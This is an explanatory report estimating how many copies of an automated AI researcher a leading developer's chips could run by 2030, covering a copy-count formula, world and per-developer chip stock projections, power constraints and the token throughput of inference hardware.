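# How many automated AI researchers the chips of 2030 could run

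## What the estimate is and how it is calculated

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can choose what to study, design experiments, write and run the code, and make sense of the results as well as a skilled human AI researcher. No company has one yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for building one. Such a system would be software, so its owner could run many copies at once. The number of copies depends on how many AI chips the owner has, how much text the chips can produce each second, and how much text the system has to produce to do an hour of research.

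The number matters because hiring human researchers is slow, whereas a developer could add automated ones by installing more chips or reducing the compute the model needs. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that shortly after such systems arrive, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are human ones. They could look for better network architectures, training methods and data, which would make AI more capable on existing chips. If the gains were large enough, AI progress could speed up even while the supply of chips grew slowly, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.

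The count also matters if automating AI research does not lead to an explosion. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automation would still speed up progress, and a Forethought calculator starts from this point. In the calculator, the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to computing power, so the research workforce grows faster than it does today.

### Tokens, chips and what developers use them for

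Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over enormous amounts of text and practice tasks. Inference means running the trained model. An automated researcher works by inference. The model reads its instructions, the code and the results so far, then writes reasoning, plans and programs one token at a time.

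Experiment compute is the chip time used to test research ideas. It excludes the long final run that produces a model for release. To test a new training method, a researcher usually trains a smaller model with it and another without it, and compares them.

AI chips are processors designed to do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium among the leading ones in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). These chips differ widely in computing power, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the same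 figure for the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) projected how a leading AI company would divide its chips in the last quarter of 2027: 35% for experiments, 22% for generating synthetic training data, 20% for training runs, 13% for serving customers, 6% for running automated researchers and 4% for monitoring. Dean calls the breakdown a best guess. The 6% is the automation share, and Dean kept it that low because a larger share would leave the company with plenty of research labour but too few chips for experiments.

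### The formula

The number of copies that can work at once, each at the pace of a human researcher, is:

**Copies at human pace = H × s × y ÷ t**

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H | the developer's chips, in H100e | 1 million |
| s | automation share: the fraction of those chips that run automated researchers | 6% |
| y | token yield: output tokens per second from one H100e | 750 |
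| t | output tokens per second that one copy needs to keep human pace | 280 |

A researcher-hour is the work that a skilled human AI researcher does in an hour. The value of t is the number of tokens the model needs for one researcher-hour, divided by the 3,600 seconds in an hour. A model that needs a million tokens per researcher-hour has to produce about 280 tokens per second to keep up with a person.

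Six percent of a million H100e is 60,000 H100e. At 750 tokens per second each, they produce 45 million tokens per second. One copy uses 280 tokens per second, so they could run about 160,000 copies around the clock.

These inputs are illustrative, though most of them have some basis. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e in total. In the same calculation, it estimated that GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour. The million tokens per researcher-hour is the top of that range. At the bottom, the same 60,000 H100e would run 1.6 million copies. The 6% comes from Dean. The formula only multiplies and divides, so a tenfold error in any input becomes a tenfold error in the answer.

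The token yield is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that all the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second if they ran a single open model, Kimi K2.6. The rate depends on context length, the amount of text the model has to take into account as it writes. A value of y therefore means little unless the model and context length are stated. The same is true of t, and both values must be for the same model, because a small model uses little compute per token but may need many more tokens to finish a task, or may be unable to finish it.

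Mismatched units can distort the estimate as much as bad inputs. Public figures on token use often count both the tokens a model reads and those it writes, but y and t count only the written ones. Reading still takes chip time, which a realistic yield allows for. Google said it was serving 1.2 billion tokens per second, which very likely includes both kinds. If its models read eight tokens for each one they write, as Epoch AI assumed, they write only about 130 million tokens per second. Using the larger number in the formula would then give nine times too many copies.

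H100-equivalents measure how fast chips do arithmetic, but the speed at which a model writes often depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory, which has improved more in newer chips. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The yield of an average H100-equivalent on such work therefore rose by nearly 80% in that year, so a yield measured on the chips of 2025 will be too low for those of 2030.

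Another way to count automated workers, without using tokens, is to divide the available computing power by an estimate of a human brain's computing power. Epoch AI did this calculation for comparison. The chips on which OpenAI ran its models could perform about 10^25 operations a day, and a brain might need 10^15 per second, which gives roughly 100,000 workers. But the brain figure is very hard to estimate, and there is no particular reason why a model that does a researcher's job should use as many operations as a brain does. The estimate is based on tokens because developers can measure them on real tasks.

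A developer may prefer fewer copies that each work faster than a person. At k times human pace, each copy needs k times as many tokens per second, so the formula becomes:

**Copies at k times human pace = H × s × y(k) ÷ (k × t)**

Here y(k) is the yield at the faster speed. It is lower than y because chips produce the most tokens in total when they serve many requests together, which slows each request down. Suppose that running copies at ten times human pace cuts the yield from 750 to 250 tokens per second, again an illustrative figure. The example developer could then run about 5,400 copies. If the yield had stayed at 750, it could have run 16,000, and they would have done as much work in total as the workforce at human pace. With the lower yield, the workforce does a third as much but finishes any single piece of work ten times sooner.

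### Copies, workers and research output

The formula gives the number of continuous copies, each working 168 hours a week. A person with an ordinary job works about 40, so one continuous copy at human pace supplies the hours of 4.2 workers (168 ÷ 40), and the 160,000 copies in the example supply the hours of about 670,000 workers. Both totals are correct for the same chips. For comparison, Epoch AI put the combined staff of the frontier AI companies in 2025 at around 10,000, not all of them researchers.

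Published estimates do not always make clear whether they count continuous copies or the equivalent of people working eight-hour days. Epoch AI calculated that companies like OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Its method is close to the one above, but uses all of a company's inference chips instead of 6% of its total chips. It divides the tokens the chips produce in 24 hours by the tokens a person gets through in an eight-hour day, so the 7 million are equivalent to people working eight hours a day. The same chips would run about 2.3 million continuous copies.

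Useful research output also differs from working time, though the two are easily confused. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but the figure measures running time. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, 3.1 eight-hour workdays come to 24.8 hours of agents running, often several at once, and an agent can run for an hour and produce nothing anyone keeps.

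The formula improves on a plain count of hours because t depends on how many tokens it takes to do an hour's worth of human work. But it still measures labour, and progress need not rise in proportion to labour. Some research has to happen in order because experiments can depend on earlier results. Two copies may have the same idea, and many will have to wait for chips to test their ideas on. Epoch AI has modelled limits on how far research can proceed in parallel, and found that in some cases they slow the acceleration that would follow automation and in others prevent it from becoming explosive. Epoch AI also notes that each copy may grow more intelligent over time, which a headcount leaves out.

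### A system able to do the job

Everything so far assumes that the model can do a researcher's whole job. Without that assumption, t has no definite value. Epoch AI observed that people could do many tasks that the AI models of 2025 could not do with any amount of inference. For such tasks, the number of copies is zero however many chips there are.

The agents of late 2026 can do part of an AI researcher's job. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether frontier models could come up with a new machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique was a training method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts reached 15% of its performance gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This is an early result from one comparison with one paper,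 but the agents fell well short at end-to-end research, which counting automated researchers assumes they can do.

AI agents do better on shorter tasks with a clear specification. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, though they fail at 75% of complex inference-related coding tasks.

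Help of this limited kind may already be speeding up research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

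A speed-up from assistants does not mean the formula already applies. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and to become the important bottlenecks. As long as some tasks still need people, a developer with chips for 160,000 copies would have plenty of labour for some parts of research but would depend on its human staff for the others.

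## How many AI chips there could be in 2030, and one developer's share

A developer's stock of AI chips (H in the formula) is the world's stock multiplied by the developer's share. The world's stock and the developer's share have both grown quickly, but the share cannot exceed 100%, and the world's stock depends on factories, power and money.

### Chips in use now

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some were not yet running, because buyers need time to install them. About 16 million H100e were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

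The leading AI developers used less than half of the chips in operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for December 2025 that cover research, training and serving customers, on both owned and rented chips:

| Developer | H100e, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
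| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the chips in operation if installation takes three months. OpenAI had about 11%. Much of the rest probably ran open models, image generators and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements.

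OpenAI's figure has the best support because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into chips using the mix of Nvidia chips sold in each period and the power a server needs for each chip (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives a very close result, 1.64 million H100e. The evidence on Anthropic is less direct, since its 1.4 GW comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI had to guess how Google divides about 5 million H100e between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

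Sales have kept rising in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire capacity nine months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, so buyers added about 13 million H100e that year. If they add 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million H100e. Growth may be slowing, but Epoch AI found that the evidence was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

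The computing capacity of the two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, is growing faster than the world stock of AI chips. Some analysts forecast that each will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this means roughly another fourfold increase in computing capacity, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e.

### How the AI 2027 forecast compares

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI chips would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027.

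| End of year | Dean's forecast | Stock implied by Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million, if additions grow 2.5 times |
| 2027 | 100 million | about 137 million, if they do so again |

Dean's forecast for 2025 was only 10% too low, partly by luck. Dean started from a higher stock than Epoch AI now estimates, but expected it to roughly double during 2025, and it tripled. At the current pace, the stock will pass 100 million several months before the end of 2027.

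Dean got this growth rate by assuming that chips would improve by a factor of 1.35 a year for the same area of silicon and that manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area each year. Dean expected production to be limited by advanced packaging, the process that joins a processor to its memory, and by high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates advanced packaging. Suppliers of both were planning for growth of about 1.6 times a year. Dean thought they would double their capacity each year but lose some of the gain because newer designs are harder to make. The computing capacity sold has grown 2.5 times a year. If chips improved as Dean assumed, production of chip area has risen by about 1.85 times a year, so these limits have been looser than Dean expected.

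Dean also forecast that the leading developer would hold 15–20% of the world stock by the end of 2027, or 15–20 million H100e, and use about 10 GW. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW, and chips keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate, OpenAI would have about 20 million H100e, the top of Dean's range.

### The world stock in 2030

Projections beyond 2027 are based on less evidence. Dean's year-by-year forecast ends that year, but Dean expected growth in chip production to slow afterwards from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year because of the supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two relevant production lines, so AI chip production could grow by taking capacity from other products. Dean thought AI chips might use as much as 40% by 2027, and that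 further growth would depend increasingly on new factories. With chips still improving by 1.35 times a year, the computing capacity sold would grow about 1.7 times a year.

Broadcom's outlook for 2028 is more optimistic. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), the company expects its AI chip revenue to double to about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and double again to $230 billion in 2028, and it has secured the supply it needs. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so the computing power Broadcom ships would grow about 2.6-fold a year. But some of that growth may come at the expense of other chip companies. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, also said that memory shortages and unfinished buildings could delay customers' use of the chips.

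Money could become the tighter limit. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put this year's AI investment by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI expects the total for the whole industry to approach $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. Three simple paths for the world stock show how much depends on whether this spending keeps growing:

| Path after 2026 | World stock, end of 2030 | Spending on new chips in 2030 |
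|---|---|---|
| Annual spending stays at the 2026 level | about 320 million H100e | $0.7 trillion |
| Additions grow 2.5 times in 2027, then 1.7 times a year | about 900 million H100e | $2.8 trillion |
| Additions grow 2.5 times every year | about 2.2 billion H100e | $9 trillion |

All three paths start from 33 million H100e added in 2026. At Dean's figure of $20,000 each for the total cost of ownership, these cost about $670 billion, close to what Axios reported. The cost per H100e then falls by a factor of 1.3 a year. None of the paths subtracts retired chips, which matters little as long as recent purchases make up most of the stock.

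Even if spending stops growing, the stock grows sixfold between 2026 and 2030, because each year's money buys more computing and older chips stay in service. On the fastest path, spending has to nearly double every year and reaches about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI concluded that a similar rate of increase would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even the middle path requires roughly three times the industry's total investment in 2026.

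### One developer's chips

Starting from OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, five years of steady growth give these three cases:

| Case | Growth per year | Total growth | H100e at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 times | 32 times | 56 million |
| Middle | 2.5 times | 98 times | 170 million |
| High | 3 times | 243 times | 420 million |

The 2030 estimate depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting point. Using the low or high end of Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI in 2025 would change the middle case only to 120 million or 210 million.

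All three rates are below the roughly fourfold growth OpenAI achieved in both 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI reaches 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, it will need to grow only 1.7-fold a year to reach the low case, 2.2-fold to reach the middle case and 2.8-fold to reach the high case.

The developers' contracts point to rapid growth until at least 2028. Broadcom is contractually committed to deploying 1.3 GW of custom chips for OpenAI in 2027, as part of an agreement for 10 GW by 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* (2026) places more than 5 GW of those chips in the 2028 financial year. OpenAI has also leased a 10 GW data centre campus, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). Broadcom plans to deliver 1 GW for Anthropic in 2026 and 5 GW in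 2027, and could deliver another 10 GW in 2028. Adding up such announcements can overstate the total, because a chip contract and a building lease may refer to the same capacity.

OpenAI's budget supports a number between the low and middle cases. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported an increase in the company's projected spending on compute by 2030. If the $750 billion covers 2026 to 2030, and starts with the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026, annual spending would reach about $300 billion in 2030. Epoch AI estimated that Meta was paying about $1.34 an hour, or $11,700 a year, to rent one H100e in late 2025. If prices fall by a factor of 1.3 every year after that, $300 billion would rent about 95 million H100e in 2030. But rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026. If they start falling only after 2026, the same money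 would rent about 57 million.

Anthropic's commitments are on a similar scale. In its amended stock-market filing, the company projects $451.6 billion of purchase and lease obligations before the end of 2030, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Both companies could sign more contracts if their revenue keeps growing, or try to renegotiate if it does not.

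### The power check

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.9 GW to run 1.74 million H100e, about 1.1 kilowatts (kW) each. The power figure probably includes servers and networking but not cooling. At the same efficiency, the low case would need 61 GW, about as much as Dean expected all the world's AI data centres to use at the end of 2027. The middle case would need 186 GW and the high case 462 GW.

Suppose a leading developer has 12 GW at the end of 2027, in line with OpenAI's internal forecast, and then adds 10 GW a year, the most that Broadcom expects to supply to Anthropic in 2028. It would have 42 GW at the end of 2030. For the developer's computing to fit within 42 GW, its average chip would have to deliver 1.4 times as much computing per watt as in 2025 in the low case, 4.4 times as much in the middle case and 11 times as much in the high case.

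OpenAI's average power per H100e fell from about 1.9 kW in 2023 to 1.1 kW in 2025, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.33 a year. Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from the power, so this trend reflects the specifications of the Nvidia chips on sale rather than measurements of OpenAI's data centres. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a further factor of 4.2 by 2030, bringing power per H100e down to 0.26 kW. Dean expected slower progress, from 0.75 kW per H100e in 2025 to 0.55 kW in 2027, or a factor of about 1.17 a year. At Dean's rate, OpenAI's 1.1 kW would fall only to 0.50 kW by 2030.

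| Case | Power at 2025 efficiency | Power at 0.50 kW per H100e | Power at 0.26 kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 56 million | 61 GW | 28 GW | 14 GW |
| Middle, 170 million | 186 GW | 85 GW | 44 GW |
| High, 420 million | 462 GW | 212 GW | 109 GW |

The low case fits within 42 GW even if efficiency improves slowly. The middle case just about fits if efficiency keeps improving at the faster rate. That depends mainly on chips that are not yet on sale, because a developer whose stock of chips grows 2.5-fold each year installs 84% of it in the last two years. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 needs about 0.83 kW per H100e, including its server and other equipment, compared with 1.45 kW for the H100. For the middle case to fit, the chips of 2029 and 2030 would have to be about three times as efficient as the GB200.

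The high case needs 109 GW even at the faster rate. A developer with 12 GW at the end of 2027 would have to add more than 30 GW a year to reach that. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to support a little over 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic combined through 2028. The high case would be hard to reach unless efficiency improves much faster than it has, or power stations and data centres are built several times faster than planned.

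### Why the developer's share matters as much as the world total

Doubling a developer's share gives it as many extra chips as doubling the world stock. It can also happen sooner, because a developer can rent chips that already exist. The share that each case requires depends on which path the world stock takes:

| Case | World stock of 320 million | World stock of 900 million | World stock of 2.2 billion |
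|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 56 million | 17% | 6% | 3% |
| Middle, 170 million | 53% | 19% | 8% |
| High, 420 million | impossible | 46% | 20% |

These are shares of all chips sold, of which OpenAI had about 9% at the end of 2025. Dean expected the leader to reach 15–20% by 2027. A share of that size produces the low case if spending stops growing and roughly the middle case on the middle path. The high case needs either the fastest path or nearly half of the world's chips. The fastest path would also strain the power supply. Even at 0.26 kW each, 2.2 billion H100e would draw about 560 GW, roughly 40% of the generating capacity that Dean projected for the United States in 2027.

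Revenue is the main thing that could raise a developer's share. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Developers can also borrow against expected revenue. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and Google made lenders more willing to lend by promising to cover part of the losses if the tenants stopped paying. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

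Developers can also increase their share by taking over existing chips from companies that have less use for them. Anthropic did this when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

Other companies' claims on AI chips limit how large one developer's share can grow. Epoch AI found that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and they want much of it for their own products and other customers. Long contracts tie up much of the rest. About 10% of the capacity sold since 2022 has gone to China, by Epoch AI's count, and American developers are unlikely to get much of that. They also compete with each other for capacity, and at most one of them can hold more than half.

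Growth in share therefore has to slow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's chips and quadruple their capacity every year while the world stock triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Once developers hold nearly all the chips, their capacity can grow only as fast as the world stock. If OpenAI's share of the chips in operation rose from 11% to 50% by 2030, that alone would multiply its capacity by 4.6. The high case requires a 243-fold increase, so the world stock would still have to grow about 53-fold in five years, or 2.2-fold a year.

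## How many tokens the chips could produce

One H100-equivalent can generate from about ten to a few thousand tokens per second, depending on the model and the context length. This token yield (y in the formula) is more uncertain than the world's chip stock or one developer's share of it. Analysts have estimated it from chip specifications and, more roughly, from the amount of text used to train a model.

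### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and computes numbers called keys and values for every token. The model uses them in attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of later ones. The chips store these numbers in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chips have to run the model once per token.

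A chip can do arithmetic and fetch data from its memory at the same time, so whichever takes longer limits its speed. In prefill, that is usually the arithmetic, because the chips fetch the model's weights once and use them on thousands of tokens. In decode, the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory. A chip decoding a single request does about one or two operations per byte fetched, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips can do 1,250 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so decoding a single request would leave nearly all of its arithmetic capacity unused. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that one model, Qwen3, needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill.

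Batching uses much of the idle capacity, because the chips fetch the weights once to generate the next token for hundreds of requests. But each request has its own KV cache, and the chips must reread all of it for every new token. As *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains, this work stays limited by memory at any batch size and grows with the context length.

Developers use two other techniques to keep the chips busy. With chunked prefill, the chips process the prompts of the next batch while decode is waiting for data. With speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, so each correct prediction saves a pass of the main model. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations of speculative decoding triple the speed of decode at a given batch size, but multiply total output by only 1.6 to 2 because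 they don't speed up prefill.

### The arithmetic and data movement behind each token

The number of operations needed to process one token is approximately:

**Operations per token = 2 × weights used + 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers**

Every weight the model uses requires one multiplication and one addition. The second term is for attention. Layers are the successive stages of the model, and heads are the separate comparisons with earlier text that each layer makes. In decode, the data that the chips must fetch each time they write one token for every request in the batch is:

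**Bytes per step = bytes of weights + batch size × cache bytes per token × context length**

Dividing operations by the chips' arithmetic speed, and bytes by their memory bandwidth, gives two times, and the longer one applies. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out the batch size at which they are equal, for short contexts and a model that uses all its weights on every token:

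**Critical batch size = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes per second)**

Each second, a GB200 rack does 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations and moves 576 terabytes (TB) of data. With weights stored in half a byte each, the critical batch size is about 310. A smaller batch wastes arithmetic capacity, while a larger one slows every request without increasing total output. Erdil extended this analysis to several chips, and the speeds it predicted were within about a factor of two of the best that companies offered in 2024 for two open models.

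Many large models are now sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their weights on each token. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them per token. Different tokens in a large batch use different weights, so the chips must still fetch nearly all the weights, but they do only about 1/31 of the arithmetic they would do if every token used every weight. By Erdil's formula, it would take a batch of about 9,800 requests to keep the arithmetic units busy with decode alone.

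### Epoch AI's estimate for a GB200 rack

Epoch AI applied this method to Kimi K2.6 in May 2026. It assumed racks of 72 GB200 chips, requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and a speed of at least 35 tokens per second for each user. For a batch of B requests, the times in milliseconds (ms) are:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Data movement |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
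| Writing 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |
| Total | 1.5 × B | 869 + 0.5 × B |

Reading 8,000 tokens takes about 510 trillion operations for the weights alone (8,000 × 2 × 32 billion), or 0.7 ms on the rack, and attention adds more. The weights take up 500 gigabytes (GB), which the rack can fetch in 0.87 ms, but it has to fetch them again for each of the thousand tokens it writes. At every step it also rereads each request's cache of about 0.28 GB, which adds 0.5 ms per request over the whole answer.

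With chunked prefill, the time for the batch is the larger of the two totals. Each additional request raises the rack's output until the totals are equal, at about 870 requests. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit and output stays at about 1,000 tokens per 1.5 ms, or 670,000 per second. This critical batch is far below 9,800 because most of the rack's arithmetic goes to reading prompts. With 25,000 tokens of input, it falls to about 130.

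Epoch AI's theoretical figure, which included speculative decoding and some details of attention, was a little over 600,000 tokens per second. Real systems are slower because chips also have to exchange data and software wastes some of their time. Epoch AI therefore fitted the model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with an extra delay of 5 ms per token. This reduced the estimate to about 400,000 tokens per second per rack.

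One weakness of the calibration is that, before the adjustment, the model overestimated the real runs fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput. The largest runs also used substantially fewer chips than a full rack, so the 400,000 figure is an extrapolation.

### Token yield at three context lengths

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 racks of the newer GB300, with 3.4 million chips between them. They made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, or about 8 million H100e, so each chip counts as about 2.4 H100e. Dividing Epoch AI's totals by 8 million gives the token yield:

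| Input and output per request | All GB200 and GB300 chips, output tokens per second | Yield per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 2,500 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 750 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 60 |

The highest yield, 2,500 tokens per second per H100e, looks too optimistic. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — B300 vs GB200 NVL72*, a page of results from the research firm whose benchmark Epoch AI used, GB200 chips handle about 1,229 requests at once at 62 tokens per second each. The total is 76,000 output tokens per second, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for a rack. The page also gives a rate of 9,455 tokens per second per chip. The two figures match for a full rack of 72 chips if the per-chip rate counts the 8,000 tokens of input as well as the 1,000 of output. In that case, the yield is about 440 tokens per second per H100e.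 Part of the gap is probably due to the test running at a higher speed per user than Epoch AI's minimum, which lowers the yield.

A different test supports the middle yield. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays the work of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at a given speed. Requests average about 27,000 input tokens. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip at 30 tokens per second, using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. If all the agents wrote without a break, the yield would be about 700 tokens per second per H100e. But agents sometimes wait for their programs to run, so the actual output was probably lower. The benchmark also allows the chips to reuse stored context, which Epoch AI's calculation does not.

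### Why long agent sessions have low yields

A research agent accumulates text as it works, including code, error messages and experimental results. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* describes 393 recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the median request had 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output. Requests from automated researchers working this way would be closer in length to Epoch AI's longest setting than to its other two.

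The prompt in that setting is 16 times as long as in the shortest one, but the yield is 40 times lower. The chips process 16 times as many prompt tokens for the same amount of output and compare each token with about 16 times as much earlier text. The arithmetic for the weights therefore rises 16-fold and the arithmetic for attention 256-fold.

But agents rarely need to read the whole prompt again, because each request in a session repeats nearly all of the previous one and the chips can reuse the cached keys and values. SemiAnalysis found that 99% of the input in its larger collection of sessions could come from the cache. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, a request late in a session takes 234,900 tokens from the cache, reads 1,600 new ones and writes 390. Epoch AI treated every request as new, for simplicity, so its yield of 60 is too low for agents whose context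 stays in the cache.

Even with perfect caching, the chips would produce far fewer tokens at long context than at short context. At 128,000 tokens of context, Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 4.2 GB per request. If a GB200 rack reaches 30% of its peak bandwidth, it can move about 173 TB per second, enough to read 41,000 such caches. Without speculative decoding, the rack must read a request's cache once for each output token, which limits it to 41,000 tokens per second, or about 240 per H100e. Speculative decoding might raise the limit to about 700 per H100e, because each read of the cache would serve several tokens.

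The caches also have to fit in memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) compared servers using Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips to run DeepSeek V4 Pro. The B300 has 50% more memory, but its server could hold about twice as much context, 43 million tokens against 22 million, because the model's weights take up the same space on both. When the fastest memory is full, the system can move caches to the server's ordinary memory. In one test, reloading the cache for 32,000 tokens from there took 0.32 seconds, compared with about 2.5 seconds to process the tokens again.

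### What a larger model does to the yield

A model that uses twice as many weights per token needs about twice the arithmetic, not counting attention. A model with more total weights also takes longer to read from memory and leaves less room there for caches. If the first automated researchers need the largest models available, an estimate of token output based on Kimi K2.6 will be too high.

Prices give a rough idea of the difference. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run per token as Kimi K2.6, and its yield would be about 200 at 25,000 tokens of input and 16 at 128,000.

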